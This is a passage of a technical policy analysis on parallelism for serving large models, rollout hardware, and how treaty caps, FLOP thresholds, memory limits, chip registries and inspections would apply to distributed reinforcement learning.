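Rollout workers don't exchange gradients, but running inference on a model too large for one accelerator still requires links between chips. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights would fill the memory of more than eight H100s.

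In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the model's layers, as the paired machines did in SYNTHETIC-2. For each token, a group passes on a list of numbers (7,168 for DeepSeek-R1). While the group waits for a request's next token, it works on other requests.

Tensor parallelism splits every layer across several chips. A layer multiplies the token's numbers by large matrices, and each chip holds a slice of each matrix and computes part of the result. The chips must add their parts together before the next step can begin. This usually happens twice per layer, once after attention, which draws on earlier tokens, and once after the feed-forward step that follows. Each token finishes sooner because all the chips work on it at once, but at that rate a model with 61 layers needs 122 exchanges per token.

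Expert parallelism, which suits mixture-of-experts models, places different experts on different chips. In most layers of DeepSeek-R1, a small router picks eight of 256 experts for each token. The chip handling the token sends the token's data to the chips holding those experts (the dispatch), and they send back their results (the combine). *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the message sizes as 7.5 KB per expert for the dispatch and 14 KB for the combine. With eight experts in each of 58 layers, that adds up to about 10 MB per token.

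The table compares the three for a model with DeepSeek-R1's dimensions. The last column assumes two sites with a one-way delay of 10 milliseconds and ignores the time to send the data.

| Method | Data per token | Exchanges one after another | Delay per token between sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, two stages | 14 KB | 2, including the return of the finished token | 0.02 seconds |
| Tensor | 1.7 MB | 122 | 1.2 seconds |
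| Expert | 10 MB | 116 | 1.2 seconds |

Chips in the same rack exchange data in microseconds, so the delays hardly matter. Across sites, the only usable method is pipeline parallelism, which splits the model by layers. A rollout site therefore has to hold either the whole model or a large block of its layers on chips with fast links.

### What fits on 16 H100s

While a model writes, it keeps notes on every earlier token so that it doesn't have to reread the text. Engineers call these notes the KV cache, and they compete with the weights for memory. For DeepSeek-R1 on 16 H100s, the sum is as follows:

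1. Sixteen H100s with 80 GB each have 1,280 GB.
2. At one byte each, the weights take 671 GB and leave 609 GB.
3. The cache holds 576 numbers per token in each of 61 layers. At two bytes each, that is 70 KB per token.
4. The vLLM project's guide to running *DeepSeek-R1* lists a maximum context of 163,840 tokens. One rollout of that length needs 11.5 GB of cache.
5. The remaining 609 GB would hold 52 such rollouts.

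That is the best case, and some layouts fit fewer rollouts. With expert parallelism, each chip normally keeps its own copy of the roughly 17 billion weights outside the routed experts. Each chip then holds 58 GB of weights and has 22 GB left, enough for one rollout of maximum length or nine of 32,000 tokens. The whole site would hold 16 long rollouts or 144 shorter ones, minus a few because software also uses some memory. A pipeline of two eight-chip machines, with tensor parallelism inside each, stores the weights only once and comes closer to the best case.

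Numerical precision and model design matter as much as the number of chips. At two bytes per weight, the model needs 1,342 GB and doesn't fit, but at half a byte it leaves about 940 GB free. According to the CloudMatrix384 paper, DeepSeek's form of attention shrinks the cache by up to 93%. Without this compression, the cache would be 15 times larger and only three rollouts of maximum length would fit.

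Sixteen H100s can therefore run one of the largest models of 2025 on long tasks. The treaty's memory condition starts to restrict models at around a trillion weights.

### How operators serve large models

Operators normally use much larger groups. DeepSeek, and Huawei on its CloudMatrix 384, run the two stages of inference on separate machines: prefill, which reads the prompt, and decode, which writes the answer. The table compares their layouts with the one that *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (LMSYS, 2026) describes for a model with 1.6 trillion weights.

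| Layout | Chips | Memory | Multiple of the treaty's 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, prefill | 32 H800s | 2,560 GB | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek, decode | 144 H800s | 11,520 GB | 9.0 |
| Huawei, prefill | 16 Ascend 910Cs | 2,048 GB | 1.6 |
| Huawei, decode | 160 Ascend 910Cs | 20,480 GB | 16 |
| LMSYS, low-latency decode | 8 H20s with 141 GB | 1,128 GB | 0.9 |
| LMSYS, high-capacity decode | 32 H20s with 141 GB | 4,512 GB | 3.5 |

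Decode uses more chips because a chip generating tokens spends much of its time reading weights from memory. In DeepSeek's decode layout, each chip holds only two routed experts per layer and a copy of the shared expert that every token uses, so it reads few weights and applies them to many tokens from the whole group. Spreading out the experts also frees memory for the cache, which is why vLLM, an open-source program for running models, supports the same arrangement.

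This doesn't require a rack-scale domain. DeepSeek's 144 chips are in 18 machines on a 400 Gbit/s network, and each chip generates about 1,850 tokens a second. At 10 MB per token, each chip sends roughly 150 Gbit/s, which is six times the treaty's 25 Gbit/s threshold but well within what an ordinary data-centre network carries. The H800's links, slowed because of the 2022 export rule, didn't prevent efficient inference either. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports about 2,800 tokens a second per chip on 96 H100s, although its prompts differ from DeepSeek's traffic.

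The H20 results are the best evidence on small sites. Eight H20s have about 1.2 H100-equivalents of speed and less memory than the treaty's limit, so nobody would have to register them. They ran the 1.6-trillion-weight model, with most weights stored at four bits, and wrote 183 to 271 tokens a second for a single request. But with a context of a million tokens, they had room for only one request. Two machines could handle four such requests, or 16 with 256,000 tokens each, but together they exceed the memory limit. LMSYS's design also uses other machines to read prompts, which an isolated site would have to do itself.

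Smaller groups of chips are sometimes faster. With 16 or 32 requests per chip, groups of 16 H20s generated 3.6% to 20% more tokens per chip than groups of 32, because more of the mixture-of-experts traffic stayed inside one machine. But the larger groups held twice as many long requests, so a limit on site size hurts rollouts mainly when contexts are very long.

### Reducing the traffic between experts

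Several designs from 2025 and 2026 try to reduce the traffic between chips. *LatentMoE* (2026) compresses the list of numbers representing each token before sending it to the experts, which work on the shorter list. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) calls communication between experts the main bottleneck at large scale, and says this compression typically cuts the traffic for each expert used to a quarter.

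Developers tend to use the saving from compression to send each token to more experts, which has improved models but barely changed the need for fast links. In the comparison for Nemotron 3, the standard model sends 4,096 numbers to each of six experts, or 24,576 in total. The compressed model sends 1,024 numbers to each of 22 experts, or 22,528, and scores higher. Kimi K3 sends half as many numbers per expert as DeepSeek-R1 but uses 16 experts instead of eight, so both send 57,344 per token in each expert layer.

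*Multi-Head LatentMoE and Head Parallel* (2026) moves the data exchange ahead of routing, so the amount of data exchanged no longer grows with the number of experts.

Zarka and colleagues overlap the traffic between chips with computing, but do not reduce it. Their router chooses experts earlier, so chips can send data for one layer while calculating attention for the next. In a test, a 30-billion-weight model generated text 1.18 times as fast on one machine with four H100s and 1.28 times as fast on two. On one machine, at least 83% of the traffic overlapped with computing during generation. Over the 400 Gbit/s network between two machines, 94% of the time spent sending data to the experts still did not overlap with computing. The change also lowered the score of OLMoE, a small existing model that they converted, from 74.6% to 70.2% on a set of common tests, even after further training.

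It is hard to say how much time large models lose to communication. In *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026), communication takes 89% of Kimi K3's simulated running time, averaged over 192 configurations. But the fastest configuration is almost 16 times as fast as the slowest, so the average includes many that no operator would choose. Zarka and colleagues cite measurements in which communication takes nearly half the time for several popular models.

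None of this makes expert parallelism possible over wide-area links. Even if traffic really fell fourfold, DeepSeek-R1 would send 2.5 MB per token, and a 100 Mbit/s line could carry the data for only five tokens a second.

### Rollouts on different chips from the learner's

Generation depends on memory speed, so developers can run it on chips that would be poorly suited to running the learner. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), of the Chinese AI company StepFun and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, tested this in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*. They ran the learner on Nvidia H800s, and rollouts on H800s, Huawei A910Xs and BI-V150s from the Chinese chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX.

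| Chip | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory speed | Price per hour | Memory speed per dollar-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BI-V150 | 0.10 | 32 GB | 800 GB/s | $0.22 | 3,600 GB/s |
| A910X | 0.32 | 64 GB | 1,935 GB/s | $0.67 | 2,900 GB/s |
| H800 | 1.0 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | $2.00 | 1,700 GB/s |

Each type of chip had its own cluster, and a dedicated 20 Gbit/s link joined the clusters. The link was slower than the treaty's threshold, but it could carry the 8-billion-weight test model, which is 16 GB, in under seven seconds.

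The scheduling program, CadenceRL, runs short rollouts on the cheap chips in large batches and moves long ones to the H800s. When a rollout changes cluster, CadenceRL sends only its text, and the new chip processes that text again to rebuild the cache. Text takes four bytes per token, while even DeepSeek-R1's compact cache takes 70 KB per token.

CadenceRL produced up to 48% more tokens a second than the best existing scheduler and cut the time for the slowest rollouts by up to 64%. Among the mixed pools, one with no H800s produced the most tokens per dollar. The training test covered only 30 updates of the 8-billion-weight model, so it is weak evidence of how good a finished model would be.

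A rule that counts H100-equivalents underestimates the rollout capacity of BI-V150s, as it does for ECHO-2's consumer cards and RollArt's H20s. Forty BI-V150s have under four H100-equivalents of computing speed but 60% of the memory bandwidth of 16 H100s. They also have exactly 1,280 GB of memory, so the treaty's memory condition would stop a site from adding a forty-first.

### Long tasks and updates in sequence

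Staleness makes reinforcement learning partly serial. The 8,000 updates of DeepSeek's R1-Zero came 89 seconds apart on average. That pace is impossible if each rollout is an agent task that lasts an hour, unless the learner accepts rollouts that are 40 updates old. If training tolerates a lag of L updates, the staleness formula sets a minimum:

time between updates ≥ (transfer time + generation time) / L

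The table shows the minimum time for 8,000 updates when weights arrive instantly.

| Time to generate a rollout | Lag of 1 update | Lag of 8 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 56 days | 7 days |
| 1 hour | 333 days | 42 days |
| 8 hours | 7.3 years | 333 days |

These limits apply just as much to a developer with one huge cluster. Slow links add only the transfer time. For hour-long rollouts and a lag of eight, sending the full weights of a 32-billion-weight model over 100 Mbit/s would lengthen the run from 42 days to 101. Sending a file 100 times smaller would add less than a day. The serial order of updates limits reinforcement learning, but it adds little to the effect of a cap on cluster size.

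A cap on cluster size matters when the model is too large for one site. If a developer splits the model across two sites and a 50-millisecond round trip limits each rollout to 20 tokens a second, a 100,000-token rollout takes 83 minutes. At the speeds LMSYS measured on eight H20s, it would take six to nine minutes. The split model's rollouts would be about ten times as stale.

Small sites also have to choose between fast rollouts and many rollouts. A chip that serves a few requests finishes each one quickly but wastes capacity, while a large batch slows them all. In the CadenceRL tests with a 32-billion-weight model, letting rollouts run further ahead of the learner raised output until the limit reached about three updates. Beyond that, output fell, and individual rollouts took longer with each increase.

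### Three caps against two models

The table tests three limits on the size of a site: 16 H100s, one NVL72 rack (about 164 H100-equivalents and 13.8 TB of memory) and a cluster of 10,000 H100s. It assumes that:

- the developer can own any number of sites, joined by 10 Gbit/s links;
- chips run at half their peak 16-bit speed, and pre-training has to finish in six months;
- the 30-billion-weight model reads as much text as Llama 3.1 405B did, which takes 2.8×10^24 FLOP, and the trillion-weight model uses 10^26 FLOP;
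- every eightfold increase in the number of sites wastes a factor of 1.5 in pre-training compute, as Epoch AI's estimate suggests.

"Untouched" means that the limit adds almost nothing to the cost, and "blocked" means that none of the published methods described here would work.

| Limit per site | Model | Rollouts | Learner | Pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 30 billion weights | Untouched | Untouched for a run like INTELLECT-2, slowed for larger ones | Slowed: about 48 sites and 2.1 times the compute |
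| 16 H100s | 1 trillion weights | Slowed: little room for long contexts | Blocked, except perhaps for adapters | Blocked |
| One rack | 30 billion weights | Untouched | Untouched | Slowed: 3 racks and 1.2 times the compute |
| One rack | 1 trillion weights | Untouched | Slowed: slightly too little memory | Slowed: about 220 racks and 2.9 times the compute |
| 10,000 H100s | 30 billion weights | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
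| 10,000 H100s | 1 trillion weights | Untouched | Untouched | Slowed: 2 clusters and 1.1 times the compute |

For the small model, a learner of 16 H100s can train on a batch of 4,096 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each in about 16 minutes, faster than INTELLECT-2's 22 minutes. The pre-training figures are rough, and Rahman's simulation gives larger losses at similar numbers of sites.

Memory causes most of the difference between the two models. A trillion-weight mixture of experts may use only about 30 billion weights for each token, so it needs about as much arithmetic per token as the small model but 33 times the memory. A limit on computing speed alone would barely slow its rollouts or its learner.

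The rack limit is the closest match to an interconnect cap such as RAND's fixed set. It barely affects reinforcement learning but roughly triples the cost of pre-training a very large model. The 10,000-chip limit has little effect at 10^26 FLOP and somewhat more on larger runs. By the same arithmetic, a 10^27 FLOP run would need about 24 clusters and 1.9 times the compute.

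## Rules that count something other than cluster size

A limit on cluster size hardly affects rollouts, because a rollout site needs only enough chips to hold the model. Regulators could instead count the total compute behind a model, the memory at a site or the chips a developer owns, or check what a registered site is running. To see how each rule would work, suppose a developer takes the hardware Prime Intellect used for INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning and spreads it out, with a learner of 128 H200s in one building and 44 rollout sites of eight H200s each. The hardware totals 480 H100-equivalents.

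Under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the developer would have to register the learner, which is eight times over the limit. Each rollout site is under the limit, but the treaty's text covers those sites too because they work together over a network. MIRI acknowledges, however, that a ban is not necessarily enforceable. Inspectors who found one small site would still have to prove that it belonged to a larger network.

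### Totals of training compute

A FLOP threshold counts the operations that went into a model, wherever they ran. Spreading the rollouts over 44 sites doesn't change the total, so the rule still works for loosely coupled compute. Its effect depends on which operations the law counts.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The act doesn't specify whether reinforcement learning compute includes rollouts as well as the learner's work, though the wording is broad enough to cover both. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute on the model, so a company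 that applies reinforcement learning to someone else's open model probably counts only its own operations. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on how to calculate that total. As a general rule, developers should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines then give examples:

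| Compute used for | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier weights that the model starts from or combines | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
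| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. By the same reasoning, rollouts should count, including those the learner never uses, because they are private text that the model generates for its own training. But none of the examples covers rollouts. Under the rule on combined weights, a developer who uses DiLoCo to train several copies of a model and average them has to add up the compute for all the copies.

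The exemption for public synthetic data exists because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. A developer who trained on SYNTHETIC-2, Prime Intellect's public dataset of four million answers, would count none of the roughly 1.5×10^21 FLOP that volunteers used to generate it. That is small next to 10^25 FLOP, but the exemption has no size limit.

Developers can estimate total compute from either accelerator usage or the model's architecture, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. For rollouts, the two methods can easily differ by more than that. Generating rollouts leaves most of an accelerator's arithmetic capacity idle, so an estimate from accelerator-hours is far too high unless the developer accounts for the chips' actual speed.

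Under a separate EU rule, a company that modifies an existing model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as training V3, so another company could have done the same work on V3's public weights without becoming a provider. For the developer in the test case, a third of V3's compute is 1.1×10^24 FLOP. If the learner ran at half its peak speed and the rollout chips at a tenth of theirs, the 480 H200s would need more than four months to use that much.

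The treaty's limit on post-training is much lower, at 10^23 FLOP, but its definition leaves open whether rollouts count. The table shows how much this matters for a model with 32 billion weights trained on batches of 4,096 rollouts, each 10,000 tokens long. It uses the usual estimates of two operations per weight for each token the model writes and six for each token the learner trains on.

| What counts | Updates before the run reaches 10^23 FLOP |
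|---|---|
| The learner's work only | 12,700 |
| The learner's work and the rollouts it trains on | 9,500 |
| The learner's work and all rollouts, if workers write 12 tokens for each one the learner uses | 2,500 |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 8,000 updates. A run of that length on this smaller model would be legal under the first two definitions and illegal under the third. If a treaty didn't specify which definition applied, both sides could measure a run correctly and still disagree about whether it was legal.

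Outsiders must also be able to check the total. From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the act's definitions every year and consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who they cover. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the European Commission, also describes verifying declared and undeclared runs as an open challenge. In the test case, a regulator could audit the learner's logs but would need records from 44 other places to check the rollouts.

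Epoch AI lists other work that a FLOP total can miss, such as Moonshot AI's use of models to build whole training environments for Kimi K2, including the tools, tasks and scoring rules. Epoch AI still sees advantages in the measure, because developers decide their approximate compute budgets before training starts, auditors can check them afterwards, and the figures are comparable between companies. It suggests combining FLOP totals with tests of what models can do, or regulating whole organisations. A rule on the organisation would apply to the test case however many sites the developer used.

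Thresholds also go out of date. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the EU's threshold dates from 2023 and that analysts expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

### Splitting work to stay below a threshold

Any threshold gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller jobs. This is called compute structuring, a term from finance, where people break up large payments so that banks don't report them to the authorities. A developer can run the jobs one after another, each continuing from the last one's weights, or run them at the same time with different cloud providers.

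Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that cloud companies look for such splits in their own records. The method works as follows:

1. Each company verifies its customers' identities and records the hardware they reserve, how long they use it, the speed of the links between machines and the amount of data going in and out. Cloud companies already collect most of this.
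2. It compares every job with limits on total operations, operations per second and link speed. A job above all three is training, and a job above at least one is possible training.
3. It adds up a customer's possible training jobs if they follow one another, or if they run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data.
4. If the combined total or speed is above the limit, it flags the customer for inspection.

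Seferis and Fist suggest limiting a single job to about 10^24 operations where the law sets a threshold of 10^26, because several smaller jobs can add up to one large run. They would set the limit on computing speed low enough that training a frontier model within it would take at least three or four years. Completing 10^26 operations in three years requires about 10^18 operations a second, or 1,070 H100s running without pause.

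The developer in the test case has fewer than half that many, even counting every site, so the method would ignore the run. That is intended, because Seferis and Fist designed the method to detect frontier-scale pre-training. If the developer had five times as much hardware, the total would exceed the speed limit but the learner alone would not, so the cloud company would have to recognise the separate jobs as one run.

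The amount of data that the jobs exchange might reveal this. Seferis and Fist would set the limit at the size of a frontier model times the expected number of updates, then lower it by a few orders of magnitude. In the runs by Miahi and Belilovsky, a rollout worker received roughly 1% of the model's size after each update. That is ten times the limit if the company lowers it a thousandfold, but equal to the limit if it lowers it a hundredfold. Over 8,000 updates, the worker would receive 80 times the model's size, whereas an ordinary inference customer downloads a model once. A regulator looking for rollouts would therefore do better to look for frequent weight updates than for fast links.

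Seferis and Fist discuss gaps in their method. It fails if parallel jobs can train almost independently, which they considered unlikely at the frontier. The decentralised experiments they cite had at most a billion weights and ran on four machines. Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights, has since been trained over the public internet, so there is now less reason to think near-independent training unlikely. The method also assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training and that these companies share information about large jobs. Kryś and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was too slow to deal with the risk. Cloud records also don't cover machines that a developer owns.

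### Memory thresholds

Rahman first proposed the treaty's memory condition, which covers any site with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. In his simulation of pre-training, the condition cuts the largest model that fits at an unregistered site from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. A developer then needs about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and a run of 10^25 FLOP costs roughly 50% more. In an earlier summary of the work, MIRI said the condition nearly doubles the cost, so the estimate is sensitive to the simulation's assumptions.

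These estimates don't carry over directly to rollouts. Pre-training costs more because the developer has to shrink the model or split it between sites, whereas a rollout site only has to hold the weights and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. The table compares a site with 50 Nvidia A100s (80 GB each), just under the old speed limit, with a site that has the 16 A100s the memory condition allows. It assumes one byte per weight and rollouts long enough for the cache to fill the remaining memory.

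| Model | Cache space per chip, 50 A100s | Cache space per chip, 16 A100s | Sites needed to replace one | Chips needed to replace 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion weights | 79 GB | 78 GB | 3.2 | 51 |
| 671 billion weights | 67 GB | 38 GB | 5.5 | 87 |
| 1 trillion weights | 60 GB | 18 GB | 10.7 | 171 |

For a 32-billion-weight model, the condition triples the number of sites but adds only 2% to the number of chips. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, the number of sites rises about as much as in Rahman's estimate for pre-training, and the developer needs 75% more chips. With short rollouts, the developer would need fewer extra chips, because memory speed would limit the chips before memory capacity did.

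The memory condition has a large effect on chips like Nvidia's H20. A limit on computing speed alone would allow about 100 H20s, which together can read memory 7.5 times as fast as 16 H100s. The memory condition allows only 13, which together read memory about as fast as 16 H100s. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could also look at how fast a chip reads its memory. That would measure rollout capacity more directly than either computing speed or memory size.

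In the test case, the memory condition does not affect the rollout sites, because each has 1,128 GB, 12% below the threshold. But the learner needs about 1.5 TB to train the full INTELLECT-3 model, so even a much slower learner would have to register unless the developer split it between sites. Prime Intellect used almost three rollout machines for every learner machine, so inspectors who found a registered learner without rollout hardware nearby would have good reason to ask where the rollouts were being generated.

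Rahman argues that the condition would burden few other people, because research workstations with four to eight accelerators, standard servers with 640 GB and graphics farms would all stay below its limits. This is true of the H100 generation, but newer chips are faster and have more memory. Each accelerator in Nvidia's NVL72 rack has 192 GB, so a server with eight of them would have 1,536 GB and about 18 H100-equivalents of speed, which exceeds both limits. Unless the treaty also restricted sales of newer chips, ordinary users would cross a fixed threshold more and more often.

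### Registries, location checks, whistleblowers and inspections

A government could track every chip instead of measuring sites, using a registry where owners report when they acquire, transfer or scrap an accelerator. Rahman considers this especially effective against distributed pre-training, because a developer who trains over slow links needs more chips in total. That reason is weaker for rollouts, which lose little efficiency when a developer spreads them out. A registry would still list all 480 H200s in the test case, whichever building they were in, but it would not show whether they were being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

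Some proposals build the tracking into the chip. In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the location. Such a check should show whether a chip has left the country it was sold to, but it may not pinpoint the chip to a single room in a city.

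Offline licensing, a stricter rule, would make a chip stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence from the authorities. This would apply to rollout workers and learners alike, since a chip would need the licence whatever it computed. Current chips don't have these mechanisms, and only some could get them through new firmware, so chips already in use would leave a gap in coverage for years.

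Whistleblower schemes need no new hardware. Rahman proposes one for secret training runs, modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reports of chip smuggling. Rahman expects his scheme to work well against distributed training because hundreds of sites need many technicians, any of whom could report the operation. A run with 45 sites has fewer potential informants than his largest examples, which have thousands.

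Challenge inspections are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. The United States and Russia made 18 a year at each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. Inspecting one site could produce evidence about the others, but a well-designed run continues when it loses a site. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all the sites in a suspected network at once. In the test case, the learner is the most important target, because losing it stops the run, while losing a rollout site removes only about 2% of the developer's rollouts.

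Rahman rates each measure by how well it would work against companies and other non-state actors, how well it would work against governments, and how much it would burden everyone else.

| Measure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
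| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower schemes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These are one researcher's judgements about pre-training, and nobody has tested the measures against a real evader. No measure gets a high rating against states. A government can control its own registry and whistleblowers, and it may be able to make its own chips. Large pre-training runs would also be easier for financial investigators to detect than reinforcement learning. Rahman estimates that matching the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B at unregistered sites takes $441 million of hardware. The 480 chips in the test case would cost about $12 million at his assumed price of $25,000 per H100.

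Each measure is weak against a state, so researchers combine them. *Verifying international agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. To cheat, a state would have to defeat several layers at once. Baker and colleagues wrote about developers with thousands of advanced chips, and they acknowledge that many of the technologies still need to be built and tested. The layers that rely on people could reach the 44 rollout sites soonest, because monitoring devices only work where inspectors already have access.

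### Checking that declared inference is inference

A treaty could restrict training while allowing inference, so that people could keep using existing models. Inspectors would then need to verify that a site claiming to serve a finished model is really doing so. This is especially difficult for rollout sites, because generating a rollout uses the chips in the same way as answering a customer.

Researchers have proposed to re-compute a sample of the site's outputs:

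1. The operator declares which model it runs and with what settings.
2. A monitoring device records the requests that enter the site and the answers that leave it.
3. Inspectors choose some of the answers at random and run the declared model on the same requests, using hardware that both sides trust.
4. They compare the results.

A match shows that the declared model produced the sampled answers. The sample can be small. If 1% of a site's answers came from another model, an error-free comparison of 300 random answers would catch at least one of them 95% of the time. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to tolerate small deviations.

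Re-computing outputs verifies the answers that inspectors can see, but not what else the chips are doing. Accounting for work would help with that, by comparing the accelerator-hours that the declared answers need with the hours available. Eight H200s provide 192 accelerator-hours a day, so if the declared answers needed 150, the operator would have to explain the other 42. Low demand is the most likely explanation, which is why some proposals would give idle chips a calculation that inspectors can check. If inspectors could account for 95% of the capacity at all 44 sites, the developer could use at most the equivalent of 18 H200s for undeclared rollouts, instead of 352.

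Accounting for memory works similarly. The operator proves that the memory contains the declared model, its cache and known filler data, with no room for a second model. At one byte per weight, INTELLECT-3 would take up 106 GB, or 9% of a rollout site's memory. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 91% of the memory to rule out a second model of that size, and more than 97% to rule out one with 32 billion weights.

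Re-computing outputs is the most mature of these checks. During INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's validators did a version of it, a check that could take as little as 1% of the compute needed to generate the text. But Prime Intellect chose the model and had its weights, whereas foreign inspectors would need either access to weights that a company regards as trade secrets or trusted hardware inside the company's data centre. Accounting for work and memory was less advanced in early 2026, with designs but no robust public demonstration.

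Limits on communication alone may barely slow reinforcement learning, since PULSESync needed an average of only 2.4 Mbit/s to send weights in its internet test. Strict accounting for nearly all of a site's work or memory might slow it considerably, but this is a forecast, as nobody has yet used such checks at scale. All of these rules require inspectors to know where the site is, so they can add to a registry but can't replace it.

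### Keeping caps or counting chips

Rahman would keep the limit on cluster size and add other measures to it. He argues that a cap is useful even if evasion remains possible, because it forces a developer to operate more sites. Each additional purchase, building and employee gives inspectors and informants another chance to notice. The cap also works with existing chips, and it makes pre-training much less efficient because every extra copy of the model wastes compute.

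Reinforcement learning weakens one part of this argument. In the test case, a cap splits one site into 45, which makes discovery more likely but adds little to the compute the developer needs. Without inspectors or whistleblowers, a cap would therefore do little to limit rollouts. It would still affect the learner and the pre-training of any new base model.

Rules could instead count chips, however their owners arrange them. Kryś and colleagues point out that training methods that need little communication change how developers use compute but don't reduce how much they need. A limit on a developer's total chips would restrict pre-training, rollouts, synthetic data and inference-time scaling, and better compression of the traffic between sites would not weaken it. By Heim and Pilz's count, only about a dozen companies could supply the compute for a frontier training run, so governments would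 have few large chip buyers to track.

This approach depends on how complete the count is. Suppose a country has a million H100s and its registry misses 1% of them. At half their peak speed, the missing 10,000 could perform 10^26 FLOP in under eight months and 10^24 in a little over two days, ignoring losses from spreading out the work. A registry that good would keep secret training well below the largest future runs, but it couldn't enforce a ban at 10^24 FLOP by itself. A limit on site size would still help, since hiding 10,000 chips at 16 per site would take 625 sites.

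A registry would also have to decide which chips to count. Li, Nie and colleagues generated rollouts on Chinese accelerators with a tenth of an H100's speed, and ECHO-2 used consumer graphics cards. Counting consumer cards would cover a very large number of people who play games or edit video, while leaving them out would miss hardware that developers have already used for rollouts.

These rules burden ordinary users in different ways. FLOP thresholds hardly affect them because the thresholds apply to only a few developers. A chip registry covers everyone who owns a listed chip, but it requires a report only when the chip changes hands. The treaty's limit applies to fewer people but burdens them much more, since a university with one modern eight-chip server would have to move it to a monitored facility. Location checks would let an authority know roughly where every new chip is for as long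 as it works. Caps on internet bandwidth would be worst for the public because they would have to slow household connections to far below today's speeds.

Checks on inference raise a different problem, because they involve users' requests to AI models. The records that Seferis and Fist want from cloud companies describe hardware and traffic, and don't include customers' code or data. Re-computing an answer, however, requires the request, which might contain medical questions or company secrets. Inspectors could keep the requests inside sealed hardware that reports only whether the answers matched, but both sides and the users would have to trust that hardware.
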